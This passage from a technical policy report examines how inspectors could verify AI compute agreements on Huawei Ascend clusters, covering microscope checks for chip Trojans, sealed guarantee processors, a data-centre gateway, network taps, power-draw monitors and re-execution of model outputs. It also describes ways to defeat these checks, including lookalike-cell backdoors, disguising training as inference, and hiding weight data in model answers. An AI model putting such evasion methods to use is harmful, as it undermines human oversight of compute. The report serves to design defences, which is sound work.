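| 0.01% | 150 | 3% | About 30,000 |

A large secret training run would need many altered chips. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations would take roughly 37,000 average Ascends running at 30% of their rated speed, or 2.5% of the stock. A sample of 300 chips from the stock would almost certainly include an altered one. At $30,000 each, the price implied by Baker and colleagues' estimate for replacing H100s, those 300 chips would cost about $9 million, plus the cost of the microscope work.

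The verifier would have to choose the chips and take them away itself, preferably from working data centres. If the operator knew in advance which chips would be chosen, it could substitute unaltered ones.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognise an alteration when they see one. If they recognise it with probability *r*, the chance of detection falls to

1 − (1 − *rp*)^*k*.

If 1% of chips are altered and inspectors sample 300, their chance of detecting an alteration falls from 95% to 78% if they recognise only half the altered chips they examine. It falls further if they examine only one layer per chip. If an alteration is visible in just one of 100 layers and inspectors choose layers at random, *r*, the chance of recognising an altered chip, is 1%, and they need to sample about 30,000 chips for a 95% chance of detection. Larger samples can make up for occasional mistakes, but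 not if altered and unaltered chips look identical, because *r* is then zero.

### Microscope tests on real chips

Puschner and colleagues tested this kind of inspection in 2023 on four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Engineers build such chips from standard cells, small ready-made circuits that perform simple logical operations. The researchers replaced a few cells in each design, photographed the chips from the back with an electron microscope, and used software to compare the pictures with the layouts. The software missed replacements only on the 28-nanometre chip, which also produced most of the false alarms.

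The cause might have been blurred pictures or cells that really look alike. To find out which, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same pictures in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). They averaged many images of each type of cell to reduce noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections between layers. Their method found every replacement from the 2023 test.

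| Chip generation | 2023 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | Missed none | Missed none, with fewer false alarms |
| 65 nm | Missed none | Missed none, but with more false alarms |
| 40 nm | Missed none | Missed none, with fewer false alarms |
| 28 nm | Missed some | Missed none, with fewer false alarms |

However, the replacements in the 2023 test were fairly easy to spot. Dorschel and colleagues compared all the cells of equal width in each library (the set of cells available to a designer) and found pairs that did different things but looked the same, or almost the same, in the pictures. Most were logical opposites, such as a buffer, which passes a signal on unchanged, and an inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. These pairs, which they call invisible inversions, occurred in all four generations and were markedly more common at 28 nanometres.

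The researchers designed a backdoor for Ibex, an openly published processor core, to show that an attacker could exploit lookalike cells. Swapping these cells gave an attacker privileges that the processor should have refused. The altered design worked, but the inspection method could not distinguish it from the original. For this Trojan, *r* is effectively zero, so even inspecting every chip would not reveal it.

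Special microscopy might help in some cases because it can reveal dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be costly and difficult across a whole chip. They did not test whether electrical measurements would expose the swaps. A cheaper defence is to find the lookalike pairs in advance and avoid using them in the design. An agreement could require this for security circuits, and the researchers expect it to add little chip area and have little effect on performance.

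Accelerators are harder to inspect than the chips in these tests. SMIC's 7-nanometre process is several generations beyond 28 nanometres. The results suggest that lookalike cells become more common as circuits shrink, but four libraries are too few to predict how many a 7-nanometre library would contain.

The tests also assumed an honest designer and an attacker who could only swap one standard cell for another. A state that controlled both the designer and the foundry could put a backdoor in the declared design, or change the dopants without changing the layout. Dorschel and colleagues acknowledge that no practical defence exists against an essentially unrestricted attacker.

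### Verifiable manufacturing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks and defences from design through manufacturing and reaches a similar conclusion, that no single technique gives sufficient protection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* cites the survey for three attacks available to a highly capable adversary: malicious circuit blocks bought from another company, Trojans made by changing dopants, and replacement of a die during packaging.

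Each attack requires a different check. Engineers reviewing the design might find a malicious block, but they would not see a change in dopants made later in the factory. Inspectors at the foundry would miss a die swapped at the packaging plant, so they would also need to sample finished accelerators.

Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest for chips whose compromise would do the most damage. Three independent checks that each missed 30% of attacks would together miss only 2.7%. But real checks may not be independent. For example, a dopant Trojan could pass both a design review and an ordinary microscope inspection.

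An AI agreement would probably apply its strictest checks to monitors and security processors, which are smaller than accelerators and could use older, coarser circuits. A verifier could then use an Ascend chip's own reports as evidence without relying on them alone.

Ilhan and colleagues also propose neutral inspectors and ways to share manufacturing data without exposing trade secrets. Baker and colleagues agree that operators may trust a third party more than a rival government. But a new international body would take time to set up and would lack the intelligence agencies that the United States and China have. As a compromise, Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office hire citizens of other countries to conduct interviews. Microscope inspections could use a similar arrangement, although both governments would have to agree on which countries were neutral.

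### What Washington and Beijing have said

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI safety, but their announced results do not include verification. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Donald Trump resisted limits, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The leaders agreed to create a channel for AI safety, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said they also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

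Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither government has explained how this would work (Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)).

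Chip inspections would do little to verify that commitment, because the same accelerator can run a targeting system whether or not an officer approves each strike. The two countries could use a safety channel to negotiate inspections, but the channel doesn't give either of them access to the other's chips or factories.

Xi has called for coordination, but the H20 dispute suggests that China could support common rules while rejecting American tracking features and insisting on Chinese hardware. Trump opposes global rules but could still accept a bilateral agreement. However, the two countries have not yet announced limits on AI development for a verifier to check.

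American policy is also making the trust problem harder. On 16 November, three days before the summit in Shenzhen, Washington issued rules barring Chinese customers from remotely using advanced US chips in foreign data centres, according to Technopolis News. Chinese developers who lose that access will have more reason to use Huawei's chips, which American verifiers have the least grounds to trust.

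## Can devices outside the chip monitor any accelerator?

Some devices outside the chip can monitor any accelerator. A gateway on the cables that leave a data centre works the same way whether the accelerators inside come from Nvidia or Huawei, and so do cameras and seals. Power sensors fit almost any chip, but the main tests used Nvidia hardware. Taps on the fast links between accelerators, and secure processors attached to each accelerator, have to be adapted to the accelerator's design.

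### A secure processor in a sealed enclosure

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second chip, the guarantee processor. The paper calls the combination a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. All data and instructions going to or from the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect, encrypt and sign them. Guarantee processors in different enclosures can check each other's signatures, so together they can follow a job that runs on thousands of chips. They could certify that a training run took fewer than 10²⁶ operations without revealing the exact number.

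The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. For example, it might block the accelerator unless it had installed an approved update in the past three months. The chip's owner or a group of states could have the power to approve updates. The design would be open source so all parties could inspect it.

If someone breaks into the enclosure, a circuit erases the secret keys, so the device can no longer sign reports. The circuit could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

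How soon flexHEGs could cover Chinese chips depends on whether engineers build them into new accelerators or retrofit existing ones. Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that designers would need one to four years to build them into all leading accelerators. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI work, for a total of roughly four to eight years. Retrofitting would be faster and need less help from the chip designer. Petrie and Aarne think it may be especially important for countries that cannot buy Nvidia's newest chips.

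Researchers have suggested two main ways to retrofit a guarantee processor. It could plug into a spare expansion slot and read the accelerator's memory directly, which Nvidia's chips allow other companies' devices to do. But a skilled operator might be able to falsify those readings. The processor could instead replace the network card that carries data between servers, where it could monitor the traffic of any large training run. Amazon already fits its own network cards to Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

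The network-card method looks harder on Huawei's hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which each Ascend die has its own interface to the network between machines, so there may be no separate card to replace. Each server does have a Huawei network card, Qingtian, but it handles storage, management and outside users.

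### How strong does the enclosure have to be?

If the verifier only wants to know what the chips have done, the enclosure has to show whether someone has opened it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear materials. Some Cold War seals turned out to be ones that could be defeated, but an operator would struggle to open thousands of enclosures without anyone noticing. An enclosure that has to guarantee future behaviour must also disable the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules.

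Small cryptographic processors already have such protection. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest tamper-resistance rating under FIPS 140, a US security standard. Nobody has publicly broken them, although it is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state. Accelerators give off much more heat, so engineers would have to combine the protective layers with powerful cooling.

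The enclosure could surround a single chip, a server, a rack or something larger. A larger enclosure depends less on the accelerator's shape, but technicians have to enter it more often to replace faulty parts. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that rival states may have to design the enclosure together, because experts can check a processor's logic after somebody else has designed it, but physical defences are much harder to verify.

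### A gateway at the edge of the data centre

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, by Naci Cankaya and colleagues, proposes a gateway on every connection between the data centre and the outside world, leaving the accelerators and their internal links untouched. The gateway would sit just inside the point where the data centre decrypts incoming traffic. The proposal assumes that inspectors have ruled out any other way for the data centre to communicate with the outside.

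1. A request from a user arrives, and the data centre decrypts it.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of each packet's header that a sender can choose freely, because those choices could carry a hidden message. It keeps a table of the changes so that replies reach the right user.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
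4. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier.
5. The operator stores the contents for later random checks in a sealed facility, where it has to show that the declared work generates them.

Answers leaving the data centre go through the same treatment.

The replacement header values must be random, and neither side may choose them. Each side's device therefore commits to a secret number. Both devices then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. As long as one side chooses honestly, the other cannot predict the result.

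The two sides check the rest of the gateway with optical splitters, passive components that divert some of the light in a fibre into a second fibre. One splitter gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the verifier, so the operator can confirm that it contains only hashes. The operator also controls a device that adjusts when the hashes are sent, in case the hashing processor leaks secrets through their timing. A splitter after that device lets the verifier check that the hashes are unchanged. Each side supplies the processors it relies on and monitors the other side's, so they don't need a processor that both trust. Such trust would be hard to establish for any advanced chip.

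### Could it handle 100,000 accelerators?

Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway for data centres with 100,000 or more accelerators. They assume that each produces 2,000 tokens (pieces of text) a second and that the data centre sends every token in a 200-byte message. The outgoing traffic is then

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes a second.

A programmable chip costing about $4,000 could hash that much data using around an eighth of its circuits. The operator would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. The hard drives for this would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost. Sending several tokens in each message would greatly reduce both figures.

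The estimate assumes Nvidia chips, but it also fits Huawei's. Zuo and colleagues measured 1,943 tokens a second per Ascend chip while CloudMatrix384 generated answers with DeepSeek-R1. For 100,000 Ascends, that comes to 39 gigabytes a second.

Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in Python at about 39 megabits a second, and the full traffic would be about 8,000 times faster. But engineers have built the main components separately, including devices that clean packet headers at 100 gigabits a second. The designers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

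The largest remaining weakness is that an operator could hide information in a model's answers, within the tolerance that re-execution must allow. In the worst case, a data centre with 200,000 accelerators could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact re-execution would prevent most of this leakage. An operator could also leak smaller amounts of information through the timing of connections or false reports of hardware failure.

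The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving the data centre, but it cannot stop the work itself, so the verifier still needs other evidence of how the chips spent their time. It also fails completely if the operator has another way to communicate with the outside. At a Huawei site, inspectors would have to trace the fibres of the internal network as well as the ordinary ones, because the newest version of the internal network can run for more than 200 metres, far enough to reach a neighbouring building.

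### The networks inside CloudMatrix384

CloudMatrix384 is Huawei's cloud version of a machine that joins 384 Ascend 910C chips and 192 host CPUs. It fills 16 racks, 12 for computing and four for switches. Zuo and colleagues describe three separate networks in the machine.

| Network | What it connects | Technology | Suitable monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up fabric | All the accelerators and host CPUs in one machine | UnifiedBus, designed by Huawei | A tap designed for UnifiedBus |
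| Network between machines | Accelerators in different machines | A form of Ethernet | An Ethernet tap |
| Data-centre network | Servers, storage and outside users | Standard Ethernet | The gateway |

If the gateway encloses the whole data centre, only the third network has to pass through it. Almost all data centres use Ethernet there, so the gateway would need little or no change for Ascend chips. If the verifier instead treats each CloudMatrix384 as a separate unit, it also has to monitor the network between machines, which uses Ethernet too but carries much more data.

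The scale-up fabric, UnifiedBus, is much harder to monitor. It joins 384 chips, more than five times as many as the 72 that Nvidia's equivalent, NVLink, joins in one rack. Bandwidth between servers is less than 3% lower than within a server, so training can spread across all 384 chips without using Ethernet.

### Tapping UnifiedBus

A CloudMatrix384 has 48 servers, each with eight Ascends and seven UnifiedBus switch chips. Each switch chip has 16 links to the switches in the communication racks, so the number of links to tap is

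48 × 7 × 16 = 5,376.

Even then, the taps would miss data passing between the eight accelerators in a server, because the switch chips connecting them are on the same board. A verifier could treat the server as a unit and check only what enters and leaves it. Engineers would have to redesign the board for the verifier to see more.

In *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at Huawei's annual conference, Xu (2025) described the company's planned Atlas 950 SuperPoD, an 8,192-chip machine that fills 160 cabinets. All the links between cabinets are optical, which could make the machine easier to tap than one with copper cables. A splitter can copy light without a processor, provided the link still works with a weaker signal. But the interconnect's total bandwidth is 16 petabytes a second, 400,000 times the traffic that Cankaya and colleagues expect at the edge of a data centre with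 100,000 accelerators, so a tap might have to record random samples.

Engineers also need to know how the link works. A tap that only hashes data has to recognise where each message begins and ends and which parts will differ when the work is repeated. It does not have to know what the messages mean, but whoever checks the records later does.

Much of this information is public for the newest version. Huawei released the technical specifications of UnifiedBus 2.0 (Lingqu in Chinese) in September 2025 and lets other companies build products that use it, whereas NVLink is proprietary. Huawei's *UnifiedBus (UB) Service Core Software Architecture Reference Design* (2025) is licensed for anyone to reuse. A revised specification, version 2.0.1, followed in May 2026 and is free to download, according to Architects' Tech Alliance's *Deep Dive into Huawei Lingqu 2.0.1 Supernode Specification (Download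 Included)* (2026). The revision reportedly adds detail on electrical signals, faulty messages and running UnifiedBus over Ethernet, which would help someone designing a tap.

However, the 384-chip machines use UnifiedBus 1.0, and Huawei began its public releases with version 2.0. A verifier would probably need documents from Huawei to tap these machines. Huawei had installed more than 300 of them by September 2025, with up to about 115,000 accelerators in total.

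A public specification also does not help a tap read encrypted data, and Huawei plans to add encryption to UnifiedBus. Cankaya and colleagues' proposal for encrypted traffic at the gateway might also work here. The tap would hash the encrypted data, and the operator would keep the keys so that a sealed facility could decrypt selected records later. Even if the data is readable, working out whether a cluster ran only the declared job is an unsolved research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

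### Limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips

Inspectors could restrict the traffic instead of reading it. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can serve a model to users, because questions and answers are short, but it cannot efficiently join other groups in an ordinary training run, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the whole model. Scher and Thiergart think this would require physical access, monitoring and only minor changes to existing technology, but no access to the operator's code.

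Using the gateway's figures, 128 chips serving users need an outgoing link of

128 × 2,000 × 200 bytes ≈ 51 megabytes a second.

An update for a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes per parameter, is 2 terabytes. Sending it once over that link would take 11 hours, whereas ordinary training sends updates every few seconds or minutes. If the operator had to send tokens in a compact form of four bytes each, the limit could fall to about 1 megabyte a second, and sending one update would take 23 days.

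Developers are learning to train with fewer and smaller exchanges, so a limit that works today may have to become stricter.

A group also has to be too small to complete a forbidden run by itself. The table assumes that the chips run at 30% of their rated speed (16-bit for CloudMatrix384, 8-bit for the others).

| Group | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 128 Nvidia H100s | 152 days | 42 years |
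| CloudMatrix384 (384 Ascend 910Cs) | 129 days | 35 years |
| Atlas 950 SuperPoD (8,192 Ascend 950DTs) | 5 days | 1.3 years |

A whole CloudMatrix384 could therefore count as one group under most of the proposed thresholds, and inspectors would have to restrict only its Ethernet connections. Unless the threshold was high, an Atlas 950 would be too powerful to count as one group, and inspectors would have to divide it by restricting some of its UnifiedBus links. That would remove much of the reason for buying such a large machine.

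Groups of 128 might also be too small to run models efficiently. Huawei's method of running DeepSeek-R1 can spread the model over 320 dies, or 160 chips, and DeepSeek used groups of 144 Nvidia H800s to generate answers. Both could use smaller groups but would probably lose some speed. Huawei also uses separate chips to process prompts and to generate answers. The two sets pass a lot of data between them, so each group would need to include chips from both.

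### What power draw reveals

A current probe can clip around an accelerator's power cable without touching the chip or its software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one to record the current drawn by an Nvidia H200 while it trained or ran 17 language models and performed 25 other tasks. From five seconds of this recording, their software distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on.

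Training is recognisable mainly because the chip regularly stops calculating changes to the model to apply them. This step depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so power use briefly drops. Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways to disguise training as inference. After learning from the other disguises, their software caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. It caught the fourth, which mixes small updates into ordinary inference, only 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the drop in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

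This method needs labelled examples of training, which a verifier would normally record on its own chips, but an American verifier may have few Ascends. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a method that avoids this problem. The verifier records permitted work on the operator's own chip, then looks for activity that does not resemble it.

Kimpson tested this on one H200 that was permitted only to run inference or idle. During a day of recordings, the monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity. However, the model had only 168 million parameters, and Kimpson did not let the operator change how it hid the training in order to defeat the monitor.

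The initial recording is the weak point. If inspectors leave out a permitted kind of work, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, which at least reveal the mistake. If the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and fail to flag it later. Inspectors at an Ascend site would therefore need strong evidence of what the chips were doing during the recording.

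Neither study tested an Ascend or any other non-Nvidia chip. Both cite work by Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari that reached about 98% accuracy on nine types of GPU. But Rahman and Tajdari used readings from NVML, Nvidia's own monitoring software, so all nine were presumably Nvidia's. The operator also controls that software and could falsify the readings.

The method may work on Ascends, because training on any digital chip includes a step that updates the model. But the drop in power may look different on a chip with a different balance between arithmetic speed and memory speed, and Gargiulo and Kulp say that other hardware remains to be tested. Engineers would also have to find a place for the probe. The H200 in these tests was a plug-in card with its own power cable, and an accelerator that gets its power through a circuit board might need a sensor built into the server.

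### What could go into an Ascend cluster now?

| Device | Adaptation needed for Ascend | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and seals on rooms or racks | Very little | Inspectors could install them now |
| Gateway at the edge of the data centre | Very little | Needs to be built and attacked in tests |
| Bandwidth limit around a CloudMatrix384 | Settings for its two Ethernet networks | Probably possible with existing equipment |
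| Power probes | A place to attach them and recordings of permitted work | Probes exist, but need tests on Ascends |
| Taps on UnifiedBus 2.0 | A new tap, and keys if the links are encrypted | Specifications are public |
| Taps on UnifiedBus 1.0 | The same, plus Huawei's documentation | Depends on Huawei |
| Guarantee processor beside each chip | Access to the accelerator's data, probably through a redesigned server | Years away for most chips |

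The devices that need the least adaptation also reveal the least about the computation. Cameras can show that nobody has removed a server, and a bandwidth limit can show that a group of chips was cut off from the others, but neither identifies the program that ran. The gateway provides more evidence, but its hashes are useful only if somebody can later reproduce the computation behind them, which is harder if the verifier has no Ascend chips.

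Recent pilots add little experience with Chinese hardware. Amodo's pilot of network taps uses Nvidia chips, and Amodo also hosted the Nvidia H200 used by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp. A similar test on a single Ascend server would show whether training leaves a recognisable trace in its power supply. The test would need an owner willing to let researchers attach a probe, but it would not need a treaty.

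If Beijing agreed early enough, Huawei could avoid some of the retrofitting by including optical splitters and room for power sensors in the design of its next machines. The Atlas 960 SuperPoD, which Huawei announced for late 2027, will join up to 15,488 accelerators, so tapping it once it is built would be an even larger job than tapping an Atlas 950.

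## Can a verifier re-run work that was done on a different chip?

A verifier can re-run work from one type of chip on another, but ordinary software gives slightly different results on the two. Researchers have reproduced Nvidia GPUs' results exactly on ordinary processors. Another team made a training run repeatable across several companies' chips, at about a fifth of the normal speed. Neither project used Huawei's Ascend chips, so a verifier in China would probably need its own Ascends.

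### How re-execution works

For a model that answers users, re-execution has five steps:

1. The operator records each request and answer, the versions of the model and code, and the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
2. A monitor such as the gateway sends the verifier hashes of the records, so the operator cannot change them later.
3. The verifier picks some records at random. The operator must not be able to predict which, or it could cheat on the others.
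4. The operator delivers those records to a sealed facility, which checks them against the hashes.
5. A cluster that the verifier trusts repeats the work and compares the results.

The verifier can check a small sample of the records, just as inspectors can test a small sample of chips. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of including at least one false record, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*.

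Checking an answer is also faster than generating it. The trusted cluster processes the request and the recorded answer together, and computes which token it would have generated at each position. This is typically three to ten times as fast as generating the answer one token at a time, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). Each prediction is based on the recorded text before it, so one mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

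For training, the cluster repeats some of the steps between two saved copies of the weights, as in Shavit's scheme.

### Why two chips give different results

Chips keep a limited number of digits and round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the answer. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4.

- If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000. Adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again.
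- If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8. Adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

Accelerators keep more digits than this, but they may add thousands of products to calculate a single number, and each design groups them differently. In *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, Khattak and Mikaitis (2025) established by testing that the matrix circuits in Nvidia's V100 add four products at a time and those in its A100 add eight. No common standard governs this arithmetic, so chips from different companies can also round differently.

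Software affects the order too. It chooses among many kernels, small programs that each perform one operation, and the choice can depend on how many requests the chip is processing together. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that switching between two versions of Nvidia's software on an A100 changed a model's internal values by 1% to 5%.

Even tiny rounding differences can change the text when two tokens are almost equally likely. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three language models on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100, always choosing the most likely token. At least two of the GPUs produced different text for 31% to 100% of problems, depending on the model and the test. Calculating more precisely makes mismatches rarer but never quite eliminates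 them, because ten times less rounding noise means only about ten times fewer changed tokens.

### Tolerating small differences

A verifier can accept small mismatches and look for larger ones. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) gave the verifier the operator's seed, and more than 98% of tokens then matched exactly. When a token differed, they measured how much higher another token scored in the verifier's copy of the model, and averaged these gaps over many tokens. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on Nvidia's A100 and H200.

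The method easily detected large deviations, such as compressing a model's weights to four bits each, which an operator might do secretly to free some of its chips' capacity for other work. With 300 tokens, a randomly chosen batch from the compressed model scored higher than a randomly chosen honest batch more than 99.9% of the time.

Smaller deviations were harder to detect when the chips differed. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a verifier that had to accept honest work from both A100s and H200s could not reliably detect a slight increase in the model's randomness using the standard score. When both sides used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it.

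Karvonen and colleagues also tried comparing short summaries of the model's internal values, which the operator has to save while running the model. They used the summaries to detect when Qwen3-30B-A3B was storing its working memory at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit. If both sides had H200s, the operator needed to save 0.28 bytes per token. If the operator used an A100 and the verifier an H200, the same accuracy required 7.25 bytes per token, 26 times as much.

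Those chips at least came from the same company. Changing only the software on an H200 made the results of honest work differ about as much as using the 8-bit working memory did. An Ascend would differ from the verifier's Nvidia GPU in both hardware and software, so the verifier would probably have to tolerate larger differences. To decide how large, it would need examples of honest work from an Ascend it trusted.

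The same researchers audited five public services that run Llama 3.1 8B, including those of Groq and Cerebras, which design their own chips. Groq's answers were close to the researchers' honest runs on Nvidia hardware. Cerebras's were further away, probably in part because the service used an older prompt format. The audit suggests that comparisons across vendors can work, but it did not isolate the effect of the chips.

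The tolerance also determines how much information an operator could hide in a model's answers, which is the gateway's main weakness. Rinberg and colleagues found that rounding left the next token uncertain at about 2% of positions. If the operator could choose between two tokens at each one, it could hide roughly one bit in every 50 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, their checks limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. At that rate, smuggling out a large model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If a different chip doubled the number of uncertain positions, the operator could hide twice as much.

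### Imitating a chip in software

A verifier could reproduce another chip's rounding instead of tolerating it. Khattak and Mikaitis built software models of the matrix circuits in 11 Nvidia GPUs. They fed each type of chip inputs designed to expose its rounding rules, wrote a model that followed those rules, and compared the model with the chip on about ten million random values. Whenever the results differed, an expert had to work out why and correct the model. Nobody has fully automated this step, and the process requires the real chip.

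*Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced Nvidia chips' results on an ordinary processor for whole multiplications of 4,096 by 4,096 matrices. Cankaya's software imitated the main parts of a language model, Qwen3-4B. It exactly matched the A100, L40, L40S and H100 on one of the model's two main types of block. On the more complicated type, it matched all 71 million intermediate values in a test with 4,000 tokens.

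To make this possible, the operator has to record five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- how it divided the model among chips
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

The operator also saves a hash of one set of values from near the end of the calculation. The verifier repeats the calculation and checks whether its hash is identical, so there is no tolerance for small differences that the operator could exploit. Rounding errors would probably also reveal if an operator declared that a job ran on Ascends but used H100s. Some kernels round differently depending on how many requests they process together, which could reveal requests that the operator left out of its records.

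The verifier would not need many processors. Checking 3,200 answers of 6,000 tokens each, from a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, takes about

2 × 10¹¹ × 6,000 × 3,200 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Cankaya estimates that three server processors could do this much arithmetic in a day, and that imitating another chip would take at least ten times as many. A sample ten times larger, with 100,000 tokens per answer, would take at least 2,750 processors.

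So far this work covers Nvidia and, in part, AMD. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) extends the software models to three generations of AMD chips. To model an Ascend, engineers would have to study its matrix circuits, its circuits for functions such as exponentials, and Huawei's kernels. Cankaya used an Nvidia programming interface to learn which kernel Nvidia's software uses for each matrix shape, and a verifier would need the same information from Huawei. One model might not fit every Ascend. According to *SGEMM-cube* (2025), the early 910A has no matrix circuits for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The paper used a later Ascend, the 910B3, for its 32-bit comparison.

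Training is harder to imitate than inference. Some training kernels add numbers in whatever order the chip's parallel processes finish, so the same chip can give different results when it repeats a computation. Developers can replace these kernels with ones that give the same result every time, but Cankaya's software does not cover training.

### Forcing every chip to give the same result

Operators could instead use software that fixes the order of every calculation. Such software could produce the same result every time on one type of chip, or the same result across different types.

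SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, already have modes that give the same answer however many requests they process together, according to *Detent* (2026). Cooper and colleagues report that an early set of kernels for this slowed matrix multiplication by about 20%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 61.5%, which SGLang's developers later reduced to 34%.

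DeepSeek has built repeatable kernels for both training and answering users, with "minimal performance overhead", according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). It built them to find faults and keep training stable, so developers may adopt repeatable software without a treaty. But if the kernels also give the same result regardless of how many requests run together, a verifier can no longer use rounding differences to detect undeclared requests.

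Getting the same result from different types of chip takes more work. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) proposed that the operator calculate with extra precision and record which way it rounded whenever a result was close to a rounding boundary. An auditor re-running the work on another type of GPU then copies those choices. *Hawkeye* objects that the records take up a lot of storage.

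Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in a model's linear layers, which account for most of its arithmetic. In their tests, those layers gave identical results on Nvidia's A100, L40S and H100 chips. But their software cannot use Nvidia's fast matrix circuits, because these round differently in each generation. Cooper and colleagues describe exact agreement between different vendors' chips as an open problem.

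Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) have since made progress on that problem in *OPEN-1B*. They trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 48 Nvidia H100s using RepOps, software that lets anyone repeat any training step on an Nvidia GPU, an Apple chip, or an x86 or ARM processor. RepOps fixes the order of addition and restricts every chip to what the most limited one can do. For example, Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, so RepOps makes the other chips do so too. To add Huawei's Ascend chips, engineers would have to find and match their peculiarities in the same way.

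The software ran about five times slower than an optimised standard version on the same H100s, and more than six times slower on a single server. An earlier version had overheads of 200% to 300% in some tests, according to *Verde* (2025). Donaghy and colleagues used 8-bit integers to save time, which made the new model slightly worse at predicting text than an ordinary version.

Integers are useful here because adding them involves no rounding, as long as the total fits in the space the chip gives it. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) describes a language model that runs entirely on integers and gave identical results on ARM and x86 processors. It agreed with the ordinary model on the most likely token at 509 of the 512 positions tested.

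| Work | Task | Hardware compared | Match | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karvonen and colleagues | Answering users | Nvidia A100 and H200 | Approximate | Some tolerance for cheating |
| Cankaya | Answering users | Four Nvidia GPUs and an ordinary processor | Exact | A detailed software model of each GPU |
| Cooper and colleagues | Answering users | Nvidia A100, L40S and H100 | Exact for linear layers | No use of fast matrix circuits |
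| Donaghy and colleagues | Training | Nvidia, Apple, x86 and ARM chips | Exact | About five times slower |

### What a verification centre would need

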